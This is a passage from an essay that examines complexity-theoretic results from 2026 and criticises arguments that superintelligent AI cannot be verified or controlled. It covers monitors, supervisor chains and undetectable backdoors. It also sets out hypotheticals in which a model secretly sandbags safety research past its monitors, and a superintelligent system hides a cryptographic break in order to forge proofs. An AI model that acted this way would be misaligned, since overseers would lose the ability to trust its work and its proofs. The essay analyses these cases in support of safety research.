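Branwen's escape routes also work better for some tasks than for others. Approximation does not help to break a code, because a nearly correct key is useless. Designers also try to make typical keys as hard to find as the worst ones. But someone who wants to read a message can change the problem instead of solving it. Branwen lists ways the US National Security Agency (NSA) has got round encryption, including stealing keys and planting hardware bugs in computers on their way to customers. Being unable to solve a problem may therefore do little to stop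 a system from reaching its goal.

### Whether learning human-level intelligence is intractable

A more ambitious argument is that creating human-level AI is itself one of the problems that require too much computation. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues, claims to prove that nobody can create human-like intelligence by learning from data in any feasible time.

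They imagine an engineer in ideal conditions, who may use any learning method and can request as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that behaves acceptably in new situations at least somewhat more often than random guessing would. The argument is a reduction:

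1. Suppose a fast learning method always finds such a program when one exists.
2. Take a source of examples of which we know only that either some short program fits it perfectly, or no short program does better than chance.
3. Run the learning method and test the resulting program on new examples. If it beats chance, the first case holds; otherwise, the second does.
4. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, by a theorem that Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022. The learning method would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most theorists believe impossible.

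The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He objected that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the source of the examples. Hirahara's theorem shows that no fast method succeeds with every source, but the engineer needs to learn from only one, human behaviour. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources. They would also have to account for real learning systems favouring some patterns over others, which can make particular sources easy to learn from.

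Guerzhoy's objection is correct. The proof uses no fact about people, so the same reasoning would show that no machine can learn to recognise handwritten digits, but small networks do this well. The error is to treat a limit on a method for all cases as a limit on one case, which is also how people misread Rice's theorem.

This leaves open how far learning can go, which has to be judged from the evidence of trained systems. By late 2026 these systems were proving conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Van Rooij and colleagues regard current AI systems as decoys that only seem to capture human thinking. Even if that is true, it doesn't make the systems less capable, because a system can outperform people without thinking as they do.

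### Beliefs that changed in 2026

AI systems also tested many beliefs about which problems are hard. The 3-SAT algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October take about 2 to the power *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*) steps, an exponent that grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose using a hypothesis from 1990 instead, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power *n*^*c* steps for any fixed *c* below 1. They show that many results that relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold under the 1990 hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

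The same is true of neural network verification. The size of a network that encodes a formula grows only linearly with the size of the formula, so the older hypothesis implies that no sound and complete verifier can handle every network of size N in 2^(N^0.99) steps.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how far the refutation is from practical use. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best earlier methods only for formulas with more than 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. He also calculates that no algorithm built on the same general plan could beat those methods on formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

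Two other hypotheses concerned problems that ordinary computers solve every day. 3SUM is the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* places. The textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, and theorists had assumed for decades that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Claude had discovered.

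Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1.6% of the work on a list of a billion numbers. Saving half would require a list of 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers. But the way these hypotheses were disproved is a reason for caution about the evidence for such beliefs. Theorists had shown that both problems translate into a third, which asks, for each pair of friends in a sparse social network, whether they have a friend in common. They took the translations as evidence that the third problem was hard. Claude found a faster method for a version of the third problem, and the translations turned it into faster methods for the other two. A single new idea may likewise speed up many problems that seem independently hard.

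Some beliefs turned out to be true. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. For a matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc*, and the permanent is the same expression with a plus sign, *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both are sums of a huge number of products. Shortcuts let a circuit that only adds and multiplies compute the determinant with polynomially many operations. The theorem is that no such circuit can compute the permanent with polynomially many operations. It holds over every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same and the permanent therefore equals the determinant.

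According to Aaronson, Anthropic proved that the circuit needs at least about exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for an *n* × *n* matrix, and OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3, both up to a constant factor in the exponent. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes. For a matrix with a million rows, Anthropic's bound with a constant of 1 is about 250 trillion operations, only 250 times the number of entries in the matrix. These proofs move VP ≠ VNP from the third grade to the second, but they don't show that permanents of any practical size are out of reach. They also don't prove P ≠ NP, because they cover only circuits that add and multiply, whereas an ordinary computer can examine individual digits.

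The Unique Games Conjecture, another conjecture that OpenAI proved, limits Branwen's appeal to approximation. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimisation problems, it is therefore NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than a standard technique provides. As before, this applies to the worst case.

Experts were also too optimistic about how fast matrices can be multiplied, and too pessimistic about how hard the limit would be to prove. The school method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and many theorists were extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) reports OpenAI's proof that it is exactly 9/4. He had not expected proving that the exponent was above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

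The new exponent also affects checking. To check a claimed product of two matrices, a verifier can multiply each side of the equation by the same random list of numbers and compare the results. This takes only about *n*² steps. If each number in the list is drawn from a million possible values, a wrong product passes at most one time in a million. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) proves that, for matrices of real numbers, checking without random choices has the same exponent as computing the product. With the exponent at 9/4, a verifier who accepts no chance of error loses most of the advantage of checking over computing.

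In these cases, the broad beliefs about which problems take more than polynomial time held up, while beliefs about exact exponents often failed. That is some reason to trust P ≠ NP more than finer conjectures. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP fell only from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed, and VP ≠ VNP brought it back to 96%. But a handful of cases is weak evidence about the next surprise, and cryptography relies on much more specific beliefs.

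### What is known about the new weaknesses in cryptography

RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only if nobody can factor certain large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of a problem about points on a curve. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that they are, because neither is thought to be NP-complete. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could solve both quickly, so the US standards agency NIST has adopted post-quantum standards based on other problems. Most of these concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

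AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in both the old and the new methods. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. Halving the key size reduces an attack that would take 2¹²⁸ steps to one that takes 2⁶⁴. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would then need 18 seconds instead of ten trillion years.

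In late November a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the papers Anthropic published on 30 November instead describe a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, and the company saw no real-world risk to today's security. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, dismissed the affair on 1 December as a "nothing burger".

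That was premature. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some systems now in use. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

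Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They are withholding their methods, and they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

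New weaknesses are therefore confirmed, but the statement does not specify the affected systems or how much computing an attack would take. Prince's advice is the best public clue to which systems are affected. The claim that somebody can factor RSA-2048 is still a rumour.

### Which checks and limits rely on unproved beliefs

For some months, a few researchers knew that certain problems were easier than everyone else believed. A superintelligent system could have similar knowledge and tell nobody. The table shows which checks and limits would be affected if a belief about hardness were false.

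| Assumption | Checks that need it | Limits that need it |
|---|---|---|
| No unproved belief about hardness | Formal proofs, the sum-check protocol | The halting problem, Rice's theorem, Löb's theorem |
| P ≠ NP | None | No verifier for neural networks is sound, complete and fast |
| Certain cryptography is secure | Short proofs that a computation was correct, the most efficient single-prover check on human judgement | Some backdoors are undetectable, and some harmful prompts pass every efficient filter |

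If P equalled NP and the algorithm for NP problems were fast in practice, people could break most cryptography, but they could also verify neural networks completely. The algorithm might instead be useless in practice. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, who says that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

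A secret attack on cryptography would be worse than a public one for people checking the system. People who knew the attack would stop trusting proofs that depend on the broken method, and might gain a way to detect some hidden backdoors. If only the system knew it, the system could forge proofs that people still trusted, and the backdoors would be as hard to find as before.

Some checks are more exposed than others. The shortest cryptographic proofs of computation, a few hundred bytes long, use elliptic curves, so Prince's advice is a reason to avoid them. Verifiers who can accept longer proofs have a safer choice, because those proofs can rely on hash functions alone. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards also relies on hash functions, and according to the joint statement, the new weaknesses do not affect those standards.

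## Arguing from the limits to the control of superintelligence

Several writers have argued from these limits that nobody could control a superintelligent system or align it (make it act as people intend). Most of their arguments start from true theorems but then go from "no method can guarantee that every system is safe" to "nobody can make this system safe enough". That step needs an extra premise, which the theorems do not supply.

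### Systems that nobody can fully predict or verify

In 2019 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offered a short proof that a superintelligent system would be unpredictable:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict all the system's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system.
3. A superintelligent system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

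Unlike Rice's theorem, this argument concerns a single system, and it does not depend on an unproved conjecture. But it rules out only complete and exact prediction by an unaided person. Yampolskiy allowed that people might still predict better than chance. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program cannot predict its moves, but can predict that it will win and that it will never move a bishop like a knight. To conclude that people would lose control, one must also assume that control requires predicting every decision, but a monitor can block forbidden steps without predicting any decisions.

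Gumbau Mezquita credits Yampolskiy with introducing the term "unverifiability" in 2017, along with the idea of a verifier regress. Anyone who checks a proof may make a mistake, and so may anyone who checks the checker, so some doubt always remains. This is true of every proof, including a proof that a pocket calculator adds correctly, so the regress cannot show that superintelligent systems are especially hard to control.

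Yampolskiy also argued in 2020 that no system can obey every order. A system given the order "Disobey!" fails whether it complies or not. The argument uses the same construction as the program that does the opposite of any prediction it receives. People lose little by giving up this one order, since it is useless.

Yampolskiy would probably reply that partial control is not enough. A superintelligent system would have many chances to exploit any remaining mistake, and one failure could be permanent, so he puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do, neither of which can be inferred from the impossibility of certainty.

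### Three goals that conflict

Gumbau Mezquita combines his results on finite machines into a trilemma, in which a verifier can't be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound and complete verifier would correctly decide whether each system is safe, and if it were also tractable, it would do so in polynomial time. His results rule this out, though for a single machine they assume P ≠ PSPACE.

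Designers of verifiers already respond to the trilemma by giving up completeness. Arguing from the trilemma to a loss of control requires assuming that people need to recognise every safe system, but a hospital, for example, needs only one safe pump.

Gumbau Mezquita could reply that the rejected systems may be the ones people most want. He describes the drawbacks of several containment methods. Requiring a proof before every action rules out safe actions whose proofs are too long. Limiting a system to planning a few steps ahead prevents it from considering later consequences, and cutting it off from outside networks prevents it from acting on them. These restrictions make a system less useful, but they don't make it harder to control.

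### A chain of supervisors

People might use one AI system to supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never ends:

1. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches sees only part of the system's behaviour, so the system can misbehave where the supervisor doesn't look.
2. A supervisor strong enough to see everything must itself be a general AI system that can modify itself.
3. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a system will remain reliable after its next change, so the supervisor needs a supervisor too.
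4. A finite chain therefore always has an unchecked system at the top, and an infinite chain never reaches a firm starting point.

The claim about weak supervisors assumes that the supervisor sees only the system's outputs on a finite set of inputs, which the designer knows in advance. The designer can then easily build a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. But a supervisor can also read the program, and anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is "output 0" knows what it does on infinitely many inputs. Proving something about every input doesn't require running the program on every input. Gumbau Mezquita confuses the two when he writes that any verifier that finishes must inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour.

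Even a supervisor that sees only outputs can choose its tests after the system is finished. In one of his examples, the version of the system at stage *t* is safe on inputs 0 to *t*, the ones tested, and unsafe on all larger inputs. A single test on a larger input would expose it, but a system that misbehaved on one input in a trillion would be much harder to catch.

A weak supervisor can also carry out a strong check, because in an interactive proof a weak verifier can check claims from a prover with unlimited computing power. The theorem about the chain assumes that every supervisor modifies itself by a rule that can make it unsafe. Developers can instead end the chain with a small proof checker that never changes.

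The best reply Gumbau Mezquita could make is that a fixed checker can settle only questions that somebody has stated formally. A person, or an AI system with similar judgement, has to decide whether a piece of advice misled a patient. He counts debate among the methods that fail, arguing that its judge must be either too weak to see a violation or too strong to be certified. But the judge in a debate only has to recognise a flaw that a second strong system points out, although people still have to test how well this works. Gumbau Mezquita himself says that whether a particular system will ever escape its checks is an empirical question that no universal theorem can answer.

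### Error rates too small to check

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, combines a hardness theorem with an argument about risk:

1. As AI systems become more capable, their failures can do more damage, so society will accept fewer of them.
2. For a system whose inputs have *m* bits, it is coNP-complete to verify that the error rate is below a threshold smaller than 2⁻ᵐ.
3. So the error rate that society demands will eventually be too low for anyone to verify.

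Yao presents the theorem as covering small error rates as well as perfect safety, but for inputs of *m* bits it covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ. There are 2ᵐ such inputs, so if all are equally likely, any error rate below 2⁻ᵐ is zero. He expects society to demand at most one error in a billion for high-impact systems. If inputs have 30 bits or more, one in a billion is larger than 2⁻ᵐ and the theorem does not apply. If they have fewer, there are at most about 540 million inputs, and a computer could try them all. For longer inputs, three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most one in a billion.

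Testing does become impractical when a system must fail very rarely. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days if it made one error per billion decisions. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand years, people would need to run about 95 trillion tests without an error. The number of tests is a good reason to want proofs or monitors for such a system, but that reason doesn't depend on coNP-completeness.

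Yao defends his use of worst-case results by arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals would search for rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a reason to care about the worst *input*, but the hardness theorem is about the worst *system*, one whose structure makes it as hard to verify as any logic formula. A system that searches for bad inputs need not have that structure. Yao's argument would work if the system, or whoever trained it, deliberately made the system hard to verify.

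Yao also claims that safe networks have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of producing one. His proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always reduce a network's safety margin below the required level. But the margin varies continuously with the weights, so if it is above that level, a small enough change will keep it there. Yao supports his claim with an experiment in which 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met a looser safety threshold of at most a 1% chance of harm. This result shows only that safe policies were rare in that sample.

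The paper starts from what Yao calls the enumeration paradox. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for complex behaviour, but to teach a system to be safe, they would need examples that cover all those rules. Like van Rooij and colleagues' proof, this argument would rule out networks that recognise handwritten digits. People cannot write down every rule for recognising a 7, but they can train a network to do it by labelling examples. Yao could fairly reply that the network still makes mistakes, and that some mistakes by a superintelligent system would be intolerable. Learning from examples does not guarantee safety, but Yao's claim that safety is "logically impossible" does not follow from that.

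### Why one author calls alignment unsolvable

Großmann's conclusion is more cautious than his title suggests. He argues that verification is intractable or undecidable in general, that monitors miss some harm, and that training rewards only imperfect substitutes for what people want. He concludes that alignment is "not solvable", meaning that nobody can guarantee it across open-ended conditions of use. He says that the complexity results concern the worst case and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. He also accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified goals.

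His argument combines two kinds of generality. The people who use a system would be satisfied with a guarantee that covers that one system in every situation, whereas the theorems he cites rule out a method that works for every system. He is right that worst-case analysis is appropriate when people want a guarantee that covers rare situations, but the hard cases for a verifier are systems that are difficult to verify, not situations that a system might face. He also cites Alfonseca and colleagues to show a limit on monitoring a system while it runs, but a monitor can block a listed action without the perfect checker that their theorem rules out.

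Großmann's stronger reply is that a safety specification can miss harms nobody yet knows about. Suppose an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work seems harmless, but a new pathogen later turns out to use a similar binding mechanism, so the same knowledge could help someone do harm. No proof about the system could have accounted for this, because the relevant fact was unknown or did not yet exist. Values can also change, partly because people use AI. These are good reasons to doubt that a single certificate could establish safety permanently, and they would apply even if every verification problem were easy.

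He also argues that individually aligned systems can do harm together. In one of the studies he cites, groups of AI agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that none of the studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. This evidence supports testing groups as well as their members, but it does not show that groups are uncontrollable.

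### How many messages it takes to agree

Human preferences may be hard to convey even to a fully cooperative system. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, measures this difficulty by counting the messages that people and AI systems must exchange before their judgements agree. The setup has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* tasks or objectives. Each task has up to *D* possible states of the world, and a function scores each state between 0 and 1.

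Each agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each state, and with knowledge that rules out some states. It announces its expected score, and the others use this to rule out more states. The agents agree on a task if, with probability greater than 1 − δ, any two of their expected scores differ by at most ε. Nayebi first assumes that all agents are honest and reason perfectly with unlimited computing power.

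He proves that the following number of messages is always enough, up to a constant factor:

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²)

The first part is the number of messages the agents need to reach a common prior. Until they have one, at least one agent learns to distinguish more states in every round of about *N* messages. Each agent can do this fewer than *D* times, because eventually it can distinguish every state from all the others. With *N* agents, that makes about *N*²*D* messages per task. Once the agents have a common prior, they can reach agreement by a method that Aaronson published in 2005, and the number of messages this takes does not depend on *D*.

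Suppose a doctor and an AI system discuss how much a patient would benefit from an operation, and the answer depends on 50 yes-or-no facts. That gives *D* = 2⁵⁰ possible states, about a quadrillion. With one task, two agents, and ε and δ both set to 0.1, the first part of the formula is about 4.5 quadrillion messages and the second is 1.28 million. At one message a second, the discussion would take about 143 million years. With only 20 facts, it would take about 5.5 million messages and nine weeks.

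But these figures are upper bounds, so the doctor and the system may need fewer messages. Nayebi's lower bound, which applies to every possible method, grows in proportion to *MN*² log(1/ε) and does not depend on *D*. Ignoring the constant factor, it is only about 13 bits in this example, roughly the number needed to state a few numerical values to the required precision.

A lower bound that grows with *D* holds for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents reconcile their priors through a particular set of equations before they settle the question. Each bit of a message may change the odds by at most a fixed factor, and the agents' initial knowledge must link all the states without any spare links. Such methods need at least about *MN*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures the distance between the priors. If ν is 0.1, the doctor and the system need at least about 450 trillion bits.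 Nayebi argues that this class of methods is natural, but his results do not rule out a method outside it that needs far fewer bits.

Even the general lower bound becomes large if there are many objectives. If each of the 2⁵⁰ states needed its own objective, two agents would have to exchange about 15 quadrillion bits. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this also assumes that human values are irregular enough to need a separate objective for each state. A rule such as "do not operate without consent" covers an enormous number of states. The theorem therefore supports Nayebi's own advice to find a small set of objectives that people can agree on.

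Nayebi's method for agents with limited computing power requires much more computation, because the agents estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, which can take time exponential in *D*. In one example, two agents share a prior and need only agree to within one half, with a probability of at least one half. His formula still allows for about 10 to the power 10¹³ basic operations. This too is an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that agreement is that hard.

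He also proves a lower bound for such sampling methods. In the worst case, the agents' beliefs differ by only about *e*⁻ᴰ, and finding the difference takes about *e*ᴰ samples. For *D* = 50, that is about 5 × 10²¹ samples. But at a billion queries a day, an event with probability *e*⁻⁵⁰ would occur by chance about once in 14 billion years. The theorem is more worrying if an attacker looks for the event or if changing conditions make it common.

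Nayebi concludes from this result that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable". But the theorem shows only that samples can miss rare states. A trained system may still behave well in those states if it generalises correctly from the ones people checked.

Nayebi finds agreement most feasible under these conditions:

- There are few objectives and few agents.
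- The set of states is small or has a structure that the agents can exploit, and they concentrate on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous.
- They share a prior, which removes the first part of the cost.
- They can evaluate outcomes, and can sample what the others believe.
- Any noise in their messages changes smoothly. His proof fails for uniform noise, for example.

Nayebi argues that if alignment is hard for perfectly rational and honest agents, it can only be harder for real ones. That is right if control requires agreement, but control often requires less. The doctor can refuse the operation without settling all 50 facts. Nayebi could reply that his framework covers this too, because the function can score whether an action is the best one, so the discussion could be about a single question, such as whether to stop. He says he has identified, in separate work, a small set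 of values for corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

### A failure that the theorems would not explain

Checks can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Großmann cites audits of deployed monitoring systems that found gaps in coverage and opportunities for evasion. Suppose, for example, that a model secretly does worse work on safety research than on other research, and its monitors miss this. It might complete 10% of the graded items on coding tasks when its instructions call the work safety research, but 16% on matched tasks when they call it capabilities research.

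The question concerns one model and a finite set of tasks, so the developer could answer it by running the model under both descriptions. Undecidability therefore would not explain the failure. If the graded items were independent, about 500 under each description would be enough to detect a gap of this size 80% of the time. Worst-case hardness would not explain the failure either, since nobody would have to search an exponential number of inputs.

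Schneider's conditions for monitors would explain part of it. Whether a model is underperforming depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, so a monitor that watches only one run cannot reliably tell whether the model could have done better. But if the model also abandoned solutions that worked, a better monitor might detect this from one run. The practical remedy would be to compare runs under different conditions and improve the monitors. A model that detected the comparison could still behave the same way in both conditions, but this is a problem of test design rather than computability.

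### What people might do instead

Yampolskiy concludes that people should not develop advanced AI without proof that they can control it. Großmann quotes a similar demand from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development to stop until the alignment problem is solved. If a solution must guarantee safety for every system in every situation, the wait will never end, and Großmann warns that it could delay measures that are already needed. But if strong evidence about one system is enough, the theorems do not rule out a solution. The best argument for not building a superintelligent system is that nobody yet has such evidence and a failure could be irreversible. This is an argument about risk, and its supporters would still need to explain how to stop every developer.

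A less restrictive policy is to build only what people can verify. Yao describes this as limiting a system's capability until verification is feasible. People can also limit what a capable system is allowed to do. A system might reason in ways that nobody can follow, while a small program that has been proven correct checks every command the system sends to a machine. This policy is easiest to apply to software and equipment with precise specifications. It would exclude many of the uses people want most, such as open-ended advice, because nobody can specify them completely.

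The remaining option is to accept a risk that people have measured. Nayebi suggests setting separate error limits for the most dangerous situations and testing those intensively. Großmann would monitor AI's effects on society continuously, restrict some uses, and keep those who deploy AI responsible for the results. This approach works best when failures are frequent enough to measure and mild enough to correct. Nobody can estimate the rate of a permanent catastrophe by waiting for several to happen, as a shop could with mistaken refunds.

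People can apply different policies to different actions of the same system. A hospital could let an AI system suggest treatments and record how often doctors find its suggestions wrong. It could let the system request painkillers only through the pump with the proven dose limit. And it can refuse to let the system change that limit if nobody can show that the system would do so safely.
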